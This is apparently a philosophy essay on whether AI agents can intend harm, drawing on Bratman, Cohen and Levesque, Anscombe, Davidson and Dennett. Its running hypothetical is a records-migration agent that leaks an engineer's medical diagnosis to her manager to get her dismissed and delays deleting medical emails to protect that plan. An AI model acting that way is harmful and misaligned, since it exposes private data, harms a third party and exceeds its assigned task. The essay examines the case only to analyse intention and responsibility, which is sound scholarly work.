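Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned Bratman's ideas into a formal logic. They build intention out of what they call a persistent goal. Roughly, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

- it believes that *p* is not yet true;
- *p* becomes true in every future that it has chosen to pursue;
- it will keep choosing such futures until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

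Roughly, to intend an act is to have a persistent goal of having knowingly done it. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call an agent that meets the third condition fanatically committed.

The third condition keeps expected side effects from counting as intended. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) give the example of a man who intends to visit the dentist and believes that it will hurt, so every future he has chosen contains pain. If he learns that the dentist now uses a better anaesthetic, he stops choosing futures with pain, although the pain has not happened and is still possible. The pain was therefore never a persistent goal. If he learns instead that the dentist is ill, he looks for another dentist.

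In the variant of the records case, the agent would similarly drop the dismissal from its chosen futures if it learned that the new system hid medical records after all. In the main case, it would look for another way to get the engineer dismissed if it learned that the manager never reads email. But the strict definition gives the wrong result if the engineer changes her mind and approves the move. The agent would then lose interest in her dismissal even though it was neither achieved nor impossible, so the dismissal would not count as a persistent goal in the main case either. Hardly any means would pass this test, since people drop a means once they no longer need it.

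Cohen and Levesque therefore allow a goal to depend on a background belief, so that the agent may also give up the goal when it gives up the belief. The dismissal can then be a persistent goal relative to the belief that the engineer will block the move. But in the variant, the agent keeps the dismissal in its chosen futures for as long as it intends the move and believes that the move will expose her record. If any belief can serve as the background, her dismissal is a persistent goal relative to that belief, and the side effect counts as intended after all. To exclude the side effect, the background has to be the agent's reason for pursuing the dismissal, not just something that makes the dismissal predictable. The logic then assumes the distinction between means and side effects that it was meant to explain.

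### Three optimisers

Three simplified versions of the records agent differ in how far they meet Bratman's marks:

| Optimiser | Reasons about how to cause the harm | Rules out plans that would prevent it | Adjusts to keep it on track | Resists reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that keeps its plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it monitors the result | Yes |
| Planner that recomputes at every step | Yes, from scratch each time | In effect, because they score lower | Yes, while the best route includes the harm | No |
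| Trained policy without planning | No | No | Only where training prepared it to | No |

The first planner searches once, stores the best plan it finds and fills in the details later. On Monday it settles on having the engineer dismissed, and on Tuesday it works out whether the manager is more likely to read an email or a printed report. When someone then asks it to delete all messages containing medical information from the manager's inbox, it puts the task off until after Friday because doing it now would spoil the plan. When the first email bounces, it tries another address. This planner meets all three marks. It is also committed, because it ignores slightly better options unless something triggers its override. If it never checked whether the email had arrived, it would meet only the first two marks.

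The second planner stores no plan. At every step it examines the current situation, simulates the possible courses of action, takes the first step of the best one and discards the rest. As long as the facts and the scoring function stay the same, it may behave exactly like the first planner. It resends the bounced email because the best course still includes the dismissal, and it leaves the manager's inbox alone because cleaning it would lower the expected score. But it does not treat the dismissal as settled. If a second approver becomes available on Wednesday and offers a slightly better chance of finishing on time, the planner switches immediately. If the two routes have equal scores, it may go back and forth between them and finish neither.

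An optimising agent's conclusions are interim reports of the type Davidson described. This need not be a defect. As Cariani notes, an agent that can deliberate with almost no time or effort doesn't need a separate filter on the options it considers. So one of Bratman's two reasons for having intentions, that deliberation takes time and effort, doesn't apply to a fast enough machine. His other reason, coordination, still applies, because colleagues can't easily work with an agent that might change its plan at any moment.

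Some researchers think that people plan much as the second planner does. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) criticises Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning and defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts reasoning about how to do it. If planning is simulation, people compare ends and means in the same process, and an intention at best forms during planning, not before it. The evidence comes from two-stage tasks, in which the first choice affects which options will be available in the second stage. When experimenters change the probabilities linking the stages, or the second-stage rewards, people's first choices change accordingly.

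This is good evidence that people simulate outcomes before they choose, but weaker evidence against Bratman's account of what happens afterwards. A short laboratory task gives people little reason to hold on to a plan for weeks or arrange other plans around it, which is what he thinks intentions are for. People could choose a means and an end together by simulation and then commit to both.

The third optimiser is a trained network that neither simulates anything nor consults a stored plan. During training, an algorithm estimates how well each action tends to turn out in a given situation and corrects the estimate after each trial:

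new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose the estimate for emailing a private diagnosis starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and a finished project counts as 1. The estimate rises to 0.1 after one success, 0.19 after two, and 0.271 after three. Meanwhile, the algorithm adjusts the network to favour actions with high estimates.

The engineer doesn't appear in the formula, but the estimate rises because of dismissals in the training simulations. If the simulated managers had ignored the emails, no project would have finished and the estimate would have stayed at 0. In that sense, training was guided towards the harm. Natural selection gave nettles their stings in a similar way, because animals that got hurt left the plants alone, but this doesn't show that a nettle adjusts its behaviour to make sure the sting hurts.

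The marks depend on whether anything guides the policy towards the harm while it is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action describes a related argument by Harry Frankfurt, who held that an action differs from a mere bodily movement because the agent guides it while it happens, not because of the events that came before it. On this view, training can explain why a policy sends the email without making the email part of an attempt to get anyone dismissed.

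This can be hard to judge from behaviour alone. If emails sometimes bounced in training, the policy may have learned to resend them, and so will look as if it is keeping the dismissal on track. The difference appears in situations that training did not cover. Suppose the deputy announces that he will not approve the move either. A planner that registers this stops trying to get the engineer dismissed, because her dismissal no longer helps, whereas the policy may go on sending diagnoses until someone retrains it. Adjustment is a matter of degree, and Bratman's marks don't specify how many new situations a policy must handle before its responses count as adjustment.

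A skilled human killer may also act by trained reflex, but he trained those reflexes in order to use them, and he still has a plan that determines when he stops. The simple policy has no such plan. A larger network might learn to plan internally, even if its designers did not intend it to, and it would then resemble one of the first two optimisers.

### A separate standard for machines

In 1992, Bratman wondered whether artificial planners should be more stubborn than people. He was responding to Edward McClennen's discussion of a puzzle devised by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she really intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her sick but not kill her. She gets the money in the morning, so by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink the toxin. Because she can foresee this, she will struggle to form the intention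 at midnight. McClennen thinks she should adopt a policy of sticking to such plans, collect the money and then drink.

Bratman disagrees. He thinks that someone should abandon a plan when it is obvious to her that she would do better to abandon it, even if the habit of sticking to plans usually serves her well. Keeping the plan would resemble what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is obeying a rule adopted for its good results when breaking it would plainly have better ones.

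But Bratman conjectures that people who design artificial planners can ignore this problem. A designer can choose the policy on reconsideration that works best in the long run and build it in. Because she does not carry out the plan, she never has to justify to herself both the policy and an act that looks pointless. A well-designed machine might therefore drink the toxin when a reasonable person would not. In a reply, Laura DeHelian and McClennen defended another view of planning, which they thought compatible with Bratman's account of plans. They argued that this view also reduces Smart's problem and gives no reason to apply different standards to artificial and human intelligence.

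Bratman's conjecture depends on separating the designer's reasoning from the machine's. That was easy with the programs of 1992, which followed their reconsideration rules without reasoning about their purpose. It is harder with a language-model agent that can state the purpose of its own instructions and identify a case where following them defeats that purpose. Such an agent is more like the reflective people for whom Bratman thought Smart's problem was serious.

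Even if right, the conjecture concerns how stable a machine's intentions should be, not whether it has any. An investigator who applied human standards might think a planner malicious because it kept pursuing the dismissal after a harmless route had opened, when it was only following a rule that usually saves time. The investigator might also think a planner had no aims because it changed its plans every second, when it was only thinking quickly.

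### Whether guidance is enough

The case for requiring commitment is that the means principle is about intention, and intention includes commitment. But Bratman did not design his theory to support the moral principle. In a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes, he writes that his main interest is "the commonsense psychology that underlies" the principle, rather than the principle itself. One can accept his account of planning and still deny that the principle depends on all of it.

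People can also act intentionally without planning to, as when someone waves her arm without deciding in advance to do so, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention. A terror bomber who decides only when he is over the target still breaks the means principle. Bratman's defenders could reply that this bomber is also committed, if only for a few seconds. But in that weak sense the recomputing planner is also committed whenever it acts, so requiring commitment no longer excludes it. Sergio Tenenbaum goes further and argues that the rational demands on an action in progress already explain everything that intentions about the future were supposed to explain, so a separate mental state is unnecessary.

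A terror bomber might ask himself every second whether to kill the civilians, and answer yes each time because their deaths would end the war. He is not committed in Bratman's sense, since he would drop the plan as soon as he thought of a slightly better one. But his victims' complaint is at least as strong as it would be against a committed bomber. If the objection to using people is Quinn's, that it treats them as available for the agent's purposes, it applies each time he decides to kill them.

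Guidance also has support in the older doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on double effect suggests reading Aquinas's limit on force in self-defence as a ban on adjusting one's efforts to the goal of killing. Someone who did so would strike more viciously than defence requires. On that reading, the doctrine forbids a defender to aim his efforts at killing as he fights, whether or not he decided to kill beforehand.

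A stored plan seems to add something in one type of case. Di Nucci considers two pilots with the same goal and the same beliefs. They believe that killing the children and destroying the factory would each weaken the enemy, and they know that they can't do one without the other. He asks where any difference in their intentions could come from. Bratman can answer that they have adopted different plans. If the bombs somehow hit only the school, the pilot who planned to destroy the factory still has to destroy it. A recomputing planner has no such plan. It aims to weaken the enemy by whichever route works, so if only the school is hit, it may count the mission a success and fly home. But this case can also be explained in terms of guidance. The planner is ready to bring about the children's deaths as a means whenever the factory route fails, and when both routes succeed together, there may be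 no further fact about which one it was using.

The strongest reason to doubt that guidance is enough comes from very simple machines. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course to hit an aircraft, much as the automatic clamp adjusts its grip, but few people think that it intends to kill the pilot. An engineer could add a crude form of commitment by programming the missile to lock on to one aircraft and ignore any other unless it was much closer. The missile would then have some resistance to reconsideration, but it would seem no more capable of intending a death. It would still have no idea that there was a pilot in the aircraft or that it was killing him.

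## Anscombe's account: the question "Why?" and knowing what one is doing

Anscombe's *Intention* treats agents' knowledge of their own actions as closely tied to what makes those actions intentional. This gives a reason to think it matters that the missile doesn't know what it is doing. Wiseman argues that the book grew out of Anscombe's ethical and political disputes at the time, including her opposition in 1956 to Oxford University's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. Truman had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Anscombe objected that he had chosen to kill innocent people as a means to his ends.

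### Which "Why?"

Anscombe holds that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Speaks (2004) distinguishes three senses in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*. If someone reports that the cafeteria is serving french fries, "Why?" can be a request for evidence, and the answer might be that they read it on the sign. If the lights go out, it is a request for a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture, it is a request for his reason, perhaps that he needed more coffee.

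Anscombe means the sense of "Why?" that asks for a reason for acting. She can't define it that way, because the idea of a reason for acting is too close to the idea she wants to explain. Instead she describes how people can reject the question, for example by saying "I didn't know I was doing that." The question also fails to apply if the agent knows about the movement only by observing it. Speaks imagines a patient in physical therapy who sees in a mirror that a machine is turning her arm. She knows that her arm is going round, but she has no reason for turning it.

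Someone who answers "No particular reason" does not reject the question "Why?", since people do some things idly. But Anscombe argues that if nobody could ever give any other answer, intentional action would not exist.

An action has many true descriptions and may be intentional under only some of them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) gives the example of Oedipus, who with one blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally. An investigator therefore has to ask under which descriptions, if any, the records agent's email was intentional.

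### The man at the pump

In the full version of Anscombe's example, a man is moving his arm up and down. He is working a pump, which sends water to a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the water. The leaders of a murderous government live in the house, and he wants them dead.

Suppose we ask why a man is moving his arm, and the answer is that he is working a pump. He is pumping to fill a house's water supply, and he is filling the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is already doing. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares these descriptions to a set of nested dolls. In reverse order, they answer the question "How?", since he is poisoning the people by filling the supply, and filling it by pumping.

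The man also hopes that better rulers will take over and create a utopia. On Millgram's reading, this hope is not part of the action because he has no working idea of how the change of government would lead to utopia. His ideas about how things work need not be correct, but a person who knows that her camera is in the basement cannot be going upstairs to get it.

As the man pumps, his arm also casts a shadow on some rocks, and the pump clicks. These effects of the pumping are not part of the order because they are not steps towards anything he is trying to achieve.

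The poisoning also falls outside the order for the worker who keeps pumping only for his pay. Anscombe denies that he poisons the household intentionally, because "I was only doing my job" is not the kind of answer that would make the poisoning intentional. But she doesn't think people can decide what they intend just by announcing it. If the worker had added more poison when the household failed to fall ill, his job would not explain what he did, whatever he told himself.

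The order also separates the two versions of the records case. In the main case, the agent emails the manager to inform him, informs him to get the engineer dismissed, and gets her dismissed so that her deputy will approve the move. In the variant, the agent starts the move and the engineer loses her job, but her dismissal, like the shadow on the rocks, is not a step in the order.

Asking "How?" also gives a partial answer to Bennett's closeness problem. The terror bomber may say that he needs the civilians only to seem dead, but he is making them seem dead by killing them, so the killing belongs to the order. Bennett could reply that the bomber makes them seem dead by wrecking their bodies, and that the permanence of the damage contributes nothing to his plan.

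### The shopper and the detective

People can usually say what they are doing without watching themselves to find out. Anscombe compares this to how a man knows that his knee is bent without relying on a tingle in it. She calls people's knowledge of their own intentional actions practical knowledge.

In Anscombe's best-known illustration, a man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they relate to the shopping in opposite ways. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man has bought margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing his list. The detective's mistake is in his list, and he should change it. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list, and Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether he wrote the list himself or his wife gave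 it to him.

Xu separates three claims in this part of the book: that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, that they know it without observation, and that their knowledge is "the cause of what it understands" and does not derive from it. Anscombe illustrates the last claim with a man who directs a project without seeing it and knows what his workers are doing because he gave the orders. She recognises the obvious problem of how this can be knowledge if the workers don't carry out the orders.

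A standard counterexample is a man who presses hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies at once, unsure whether the marks will reach the last sheet. If they do, he has made ten copies intentionally, although he didn't know that he was doing so. *Practical Knowledge*, a book chapter on the last part of Anscombe's argument, concludes that doing something intentionally doesn't strictly require knowing that one is doing it. Speaks discusses a weaker rule, that anyone who acts intentionally is doing something that he believes he is doing. The man satisfies this rule because he believes that he is pressing on the pad. But the rule doesn't show which of an agent's other acts are intentional, so it would help little in deciding whether the records agent intended the dismissal.

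### Intention without a prior inner state

On Bratman's theory, an intention is a mental state that forms part of a plan. Anscombe thinks philosophers are too quick to look for intentions inside the mind. In her view, they should first consider what a person actually does, which most of them leave until last.

Millgram reconstructs one of Anscombe's arguments. Suppose an intention were a separate item added to movements that are not yet intentional. That item would have to determine which description of the movements was the intended one, and nothing in the movements would limit the choice. A cook chopping vegetables could be enlisting in the army if the right item were present. Millgram doubts that this would persuade someone like Bratman, who can reply that an intention directs the chopping and so has to fit it. Speaks argues that people may learn about intentions from actions even if intentions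 are inner states, just as physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device although electrons don't depend on blips.

Michael Thompson developed Anscombe's view into the claim that to intend an action is already to be on the way to doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention raises the problem of a woman who means to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. She still intends to take the shortest route, but she no longer can, so it is hard to see how she could be on the way to doing so. People also intend not to do things, such as get hit by a car, and it is unclear what action they would then be on the way to doing.

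If Anscombe is right, finding a particular inner state in a machine would not settle whether the machine has intentions, though she has not refuted the view that intentions are inner states. McGinn's *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention* traces many of her ideas to her teacher, Ludwig Wittgenstein, who made a similar argument about understanding. A pupil sees the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and says, "Now I can go on." Perhaps the formula *n*² + *n* − 1 came to mind. But the pupil could have thought of the formula without understanding it, and another pupil might continue the series correctly without thinking of any formula. Whether pupils understand depends on what they have learned and can do.

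Researchers might find a pattern of activity in the records agent's network that represents the engineer's dismissal. This would not show that the agent intended the dismissal, because the same pattern might appear when the agent merely predicts a dismissal or writes a story about one. Failing to find a pattern would not rule out the intention either, since people conclude that a man is intentionally pumping water without examining his brain. Internal evidence could still cast doubt on an agent's answer to the question "Why?", for example if removing the pattern made no difference to what the agent did.

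### Asking the records agent

Suppose someone interrupts the records agent after it has looked up the manager's address, and asks what it is doing. It replies that it is writing to the manager. Asked why, it says that it is doing so to tell him about the diagnosis. Asked why again, it says that this is so he will dismiss the engineer, and asked once more, it says that her deputy can then approve the move. The agent's actions fit these answers. It looked up the manager's address and not a colleague's, it chose the one fact that would get the engineer dismissed, and it has already drafted a request to the deputy. If a human clerk had done and said the same, few people would doubt that he intended to get her dismissed.

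Anscombe also requires that someone who does one thing to bring about another treat "But if you do that, it won't happen" as conflicting with their intention. The agent could meet this condition too. If it were told that the deputy would also refuse, it might drop the email and look for another approver.

One objection is that the agent may be making up its answers. A language model produces text that fits the text before it, and a chain of reasons can be made to fit almost any record of events. Another model that had only read the log might explain the email equally well. Its explanation would be like the detective's list, and the agent's own may be too.

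Composing the answers after acting does not by itself discredit them. People rarely run through their reasons before they act. Anscombe thinks a full chain of practical reasoning describes an order in the action, and that it would be absurd to treat it as a record of what went through someone's mind. A mismatch between the answers and the agent's conduct would discredit them, and experiments on self-report can look for one. Human self-reports have the same weakness, since people who deceive themselves are wrong about why they act, even though they act intentionally.

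It is harder to tell whether the agent is deciding what to do or only predicting it. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler discuss Anscombe's example of a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." She may be predicting failure because the exam is hard. Or she may have decided to fail, perhaps even because the exam is hard and she wants to prove a point. Evidence that she will pass should change her mind if she is only predicting, but if she has decided to fail, she can respond by leaving more questions blank. Developers train language models to predict text, so "I am going to email the manager" could be a prediction about a character who happens to be the agent. The agent's behaviour when something gets in the way is better evidence of whether it has decided to send the email than its words are.

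A related worry is that nothing may count as a mistake for the system itself. Suppose a fault sends the email to the accounts department. The agent could resend it to the intended recipient, or rewrite its plan to say that it had meant to contact accounts. Either would make the plan match the log. If the system treats these fixes as equally good, only the people reading the log can see that something went wrong.

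An agent that writes a program, sees it fail and fixes it is correcting its performance. This is so even if the standard of success belongs to the user who set the task, since a shopper who uses his wife's list also works to someone else's standard. Apologies are weaker evidence, because some systems may apologise whenever a user accuses them of an error. If they apologise even for errors they didn't make, this would suggest that they can't tell those from the errors they did make.

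### The argument from life and needs

Anscombe thinks that a chain of answers to the question "Why?" must end in something the agent wants, and that the agent must be able to say what seems good about it. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, people will ask what for. If he insists he wants it for nothing and sees nothing good about it, they will not understand him. Frey argues in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good* (2016) that this requirement and the requirement of practical knowledge are either both right or both wrong.

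This suggests a deeper objection to machine intention. The records agent can say that the move must finish by Friday because the company asked for it, but nothing is at stake for the agent if the move is late. Animals need food and safety, and people also have friendships and careers that give their aims a point. A Kantian version of the objection adds that organisms act to maintain themselves, while an artefact only serves the purposes of its makers and users. If ends have to matter in the life of the agent, the records agent's answers describe the company's ends, and the agent has no ends of its own and therefore no means.

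One reply is that Anscombe allows good to take many forms, and "I was asked to do it" is an understandable reason. People also pursue ends that meet no need of their own, as when someone gives money anonymously to strangers. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) define agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which doesn't require being alive. The critic can accept that machines are agents in this broad sense and still object that a machine can say its end is good without anything seeming good to it.

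The argument therefore depends on how strictly one reads Anscombe's requirement. A language-model agent can easily meet it if the chain of answers only has to end in an understandable purpose. If the purpose has to appeal to the agent, we also need to know about the system's point of view, which we cannot learn by asking a series of "Why?" questions.

### Animals and silent optimisers

The planners and trained policies in the earlier records cases can't answer questions. Anscombe says that animals have intentions although they can't express them, so being unable to answer doesn't by itself rule out having intentions. In her example, a bird lands on a twig to peck at some seed, but someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. The bird intentionally lands on the twig, but it doesn't intentionally land in bird-lime.

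Philosophers disagree about what makes these descriptions correct. Richter (2020) discusses three views in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*. Richard Moran and Martin Stone emphasise language, because a spoken intention sets a standard by which the act can count as a mistake. Martin Gustafsson objects that animals' intentions would then be a fiction that people project onto animals. He thinks an animal's behaviour can set the standard, given what is good for members of its species. Richter thinks observers can often just see what an animal is trying to do. Someone who knows no biology can see that a dog is trying to eat chocolate, even though chocolate is bad for dogs.

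Gustafsson's view counts against machine intention, because a planner belongs to no species and has no natural good. Richter's view is more favourable to it. If a planner keeps trying to reach the manager and stops once the engineer has gone, an observer can see that it was trying to get something done.

The bird-lime case also shows how little the planner may have intended. If the planner tracks only a database entry, the dismissal would be like the bird-lime, a true description of what it did that it could not understand.

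Researchers can also answer "Why?" on a silent system's behalf. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a method that maps the states an agent passes through and scores each one for a possible aim. Each state's score is the average of the scores of the states that follow it. If two equally likely next states score 0.9 and 0.5, the current state scores 0.7. The method attributes the intention wherever the score reaches a chosen threshold, and it answers "How?" by following the path towards the aim. This can reveal an order in the agent's behaviour, but the answers work like the detective's list, because if the agent does something the graph doesn't show, the researchers have to correct the graph.

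The heat-seeking missile remains a difficult case, because people say it was fooled when it follows a decoy flare instead of the aircraft. A cat stalking a bird crouches, waits, circles, and gives up when the bird flies off. Someone who wants to count the cat and exclude the missile can appeal to the greater variety in what the cat does, or to the cat's being alive. A sophisticated planner may qualify by the first standard, but no present machine qualifies by the second.

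### What a test would have to show

A good explanation of the email would not be enough to establish practical knowledge, because an outside observer could produce the same explanation. A test would have to show that the agent's account of what it is doing relates to its conduct as the shopper's list relates to the shopping. That requires at least five results:

1. The agent can say what it is doing when experimenters hide the record of its actions and their effects. It may consult its plan, just as a shopper may read his list.
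2. When it learns that success is unlikely, it tries harder or finds another method, and doesn't merely lower its forecast. It may still give up if success is impossible or no longer worth the effort.
3. When it learns that a step will not serve its stated purpose, it drops the step or withdraws the explanation.
4. When what it did differs from what it said it was doing, it corrects what it did. When a report of some independent fact is wrong, it corrects the report.
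5. Its account helps to produce its conduct, so that changing the account changes what it does next.

For the means principle, the account must also include the right description. An agent could pass the whole test for "changing the approval entry" without having any practical knowledge of getting anyone dismissed.

An experimenter could run most of this test on the records agent. She could ask what it was doing, warn it that the manager rarely reads email, and see whether it tried a printed letter. She could then send the letter to the wrong office and see whether the agent corrected the delivery or changed its description of the plan. To check whether the agent's stated purpose affected its actions, she could replace that purpose in its working notes and watch what it did next.

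Passing the test would be good evidence of practical knowledge, though someone who accepts the argument from life and needs could still deny that the agent had ends of its own. Failing it would be weaker evidence that the agent lacked intentions. The man making carbon copies can intend to make ten without knowing whether he is doing so, and Anscombe would allow that a cat intends to catch a bird even though it can't say what it is doing.

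## Intentions assigned by interpretation

People say that a cat intends to catch a bird because this explains what the cat does. Interpretivism, also called interpretationism, extends this practice into a theory of mind, on which to have beliefs, desires and intentions is to behave in ways that are best explained by attributing them. On this view, if the best explanation of the records agent's conduct is that it sent the email to get the engineer dismissed, then it intended her dismissal, whatever happens inside its network.

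### Davidson, Dennett and the thermostat

Davidson asked how a listener could make sense of a speaker without already knowing what he means or believes. Suppose two people watch a ketch sail past, and one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. The speaker may have misjudged its position, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. His companion can't tell from one remark. She has to look for the combination of meanings, beliefs and desires that makes his conduct as a whole most rational, which requires her to assume that he is largely consistent and right about most things. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. He thought that if no such combination fitted someone's conduct, that person would have no attitudes to discover.

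Davidson also held that only creatures with a language have beliefs, since a believer has to understand that beliefs can be mistaken. His version therefore excludes cats and silent planners. Daniel Dennett's version counts more things as believers. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains that Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, a person playing against a chess program almost has to suppose that it wants her bishop. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in many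 circumstances is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

Dennett denies that such attitudes exist only in the observer's mind. He imagines Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares by telephone. They can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth, so they can predict how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But they miss a real pattern unless they see that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements. Similarly, if the records agent would have used a printed letter or a chat message when email was unavailable, its conduct has a pattern that a list of its actual outputs would leave out.

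An obvious objection is that this view attributes minds to too many things. Anyone can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18. If that were enough for the thermostat to have intentions, a heat-seeking missile might well intend to kill the pilot of the plane it is following.

One reply is that these attributions explain very little. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), judge explanations by whether their predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to gives no independent way of telling when it will want to. By contrast, a person's desire for coffee helps predict that she will stop after several cups and want more tomorrow. For a thermostat, a description of the switch is just as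 easy to use as an attributed desire, and it also predicts what will happen if someone holds a candle underneath.

In reply, Dennett accepts that treating the thermostat as a simple believer can be useful, but he gives the attributed belief as little content as possible. As Frankish puts it, the thermostat doesn't believe that the room is too hot, only that the something is too something. Likewise, even if the missile has an aim, nothing in its behaviour justifies describing that aim as being about a pilot, so it doesn't intend his death. The same reasoning applies to a planner that tracks only the database entry "approval refused".

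Language-model agents are different because richer descriptions of their aims help predict what they do. The same agent that emails the manager might also draft a tactful message to the engineer, anticipate that she will appeal, and choose the one fact about her that her manager will care about. Nobody could predict all this from an aim to change a database entry.

### The case for models' intentions

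Interpretivists can apply this reasoning to existing systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a software agent that plans a Valentine's Day party in a simulated world. The agent's planning module receives this goal and a summary of important events from the agent's memory, and the agent then acts in ways that tend to bring the party about.

Lederman and Mahowald consider the rival idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written without believing or intending anything. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its author referred to him. They argue that even a model's new sentences can get their meaning from human writing in a similar way.

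Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference if nobody in the training data had used it for him. On a standard theory associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires intending to refer to someone with it.

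It is simpler to attribute the intention to the model than to a person. The user who wrote the prompt might have supplied it, but Lederman and Mahowald think the name "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random text generator had produced the same prompt. Readers could also supply a meaning, but they can find meaning even in marks that the wind leaves in sand. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such cases are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions as interpretivists understand them, though they have some sympathy with the view that the invented names don't refer to anything. If the argument works, language models are not inherently incapable of intention. But a model that intends to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" could still be unable to pursue a scheme against an engineer for several days.

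Lederman and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have also developed an interpretivist account of what ChatGPT wants. In a comment on a blog post by pauldfr, Goldstein denies that the attitudes this account assigns are only "as if" attitudes. He compares them to tectonic plates, which geologists accept as real because plates are part of the best theory of the geological data. He argues that the data of psychology are behaviour, so if the best theory of a system's behaviour includes beliefs and desires, the system really has them, whether or not it contains structured representations. The blogger replies that plates seem to be more than "as if" objects because geologists infer that they cause things.

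That answer matters for the means principle because an aim that merely summarises what an agent does can't also steer the agent. An interpretivist could say that steering is itself a pattern in behaviour, in which the agent does whatever the dismissal requires in many different circumstances. But Goldstein's argument is about beliefs and desires. It extends to intentions only if attributing them improves predictions of the agent's behaviour, for example by explaining why the agent keeps to its chosen route when a slightly better one appears.

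Frankish applies Dennett's version of the view and reaches a more restrictive verdict. He asked ChatGPT questions about the novelist Balzac, including where he married, whether he was in Rome that day, and where a fan should go to visit the town of the wedding. The answers fitted the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing that belief to the model. In another trial the model answered Paris, but Frankish allows for occasional failures and credits models with millions of beliefs.

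Frankish credits language models with only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player gives cooperative answers to whatever text arrives. He describes the models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". Dennett's method assigns a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs that it could meet by informing or persuading anyone. A chess program doesn't play for the thrill of winning, so the simplest motive to attribute to it is a desire to play chess. By the same reasoning, the simplest motive to attribute to a chatbot is a desire to play the chat game. On this view, a chatbot doesn't advise or warn people, or try to affect them by what it says.

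On this account, a chatbot that writes a threatening message isn't trying to frighten anyone. But Frankish attributes more desires to people than to chatbots because people's words are part of a much larger pattern of action, and the same is now true of a language-model agent. The records agent looks up an address, sends a file, checks whether the engineer still has her job and writes to her deputy. This sequence can't be predicted from a desire to give cooperative answers unless completing the task is part of the game. If it is, the dismissal is a means of winning, and someone who gets a colleague dismissed to win a game is still using her.

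In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but they think beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act. Part of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the responder can refuse, leaving both with nothing. An earlier study found that ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. This could be strategic thinking, but the earlier text might also have influenced the later offers without any plan.

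Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a large job into steps, often write out a plan and follow it, run tests, and try again when something fails. An interpretivist would naturally say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to carry out its current plan. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that its goal comes from the user, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that its behaviour may reflect a mix of influences rather than a unified set of aims. They worry most that a small change in wording can greatly change what a model does. Perhaps each session is a separate agent with its own attitudes, or perhaps the varied behaviour serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. They leave open whether models have intentions.

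Some of these doubts are less serious for the means principle than for a general theory of minds. A hired killer gets his goal from a client and still intends the death. The company asked the records agent only to move the records, and the agent itself came up with getting the engineer dismissed as a way to do so. The agent also doesn't need memories from last month to intend harm, since a person with severe amnesia can still push someone in front of a trolley to save five others. Instability is a bigger problem. If the agent sends the diagnosis when its instructions say "by Friday" but not when they say "before the weekend", attributing to it an intention to get the engineer dismissed predicts very little.

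### Arguments that models lack the required intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models' outputs have no meaning because models lack the necessary intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on what the speaker intends. They extend this point to all language, because any string of marks could mean countless things in different possible languages.

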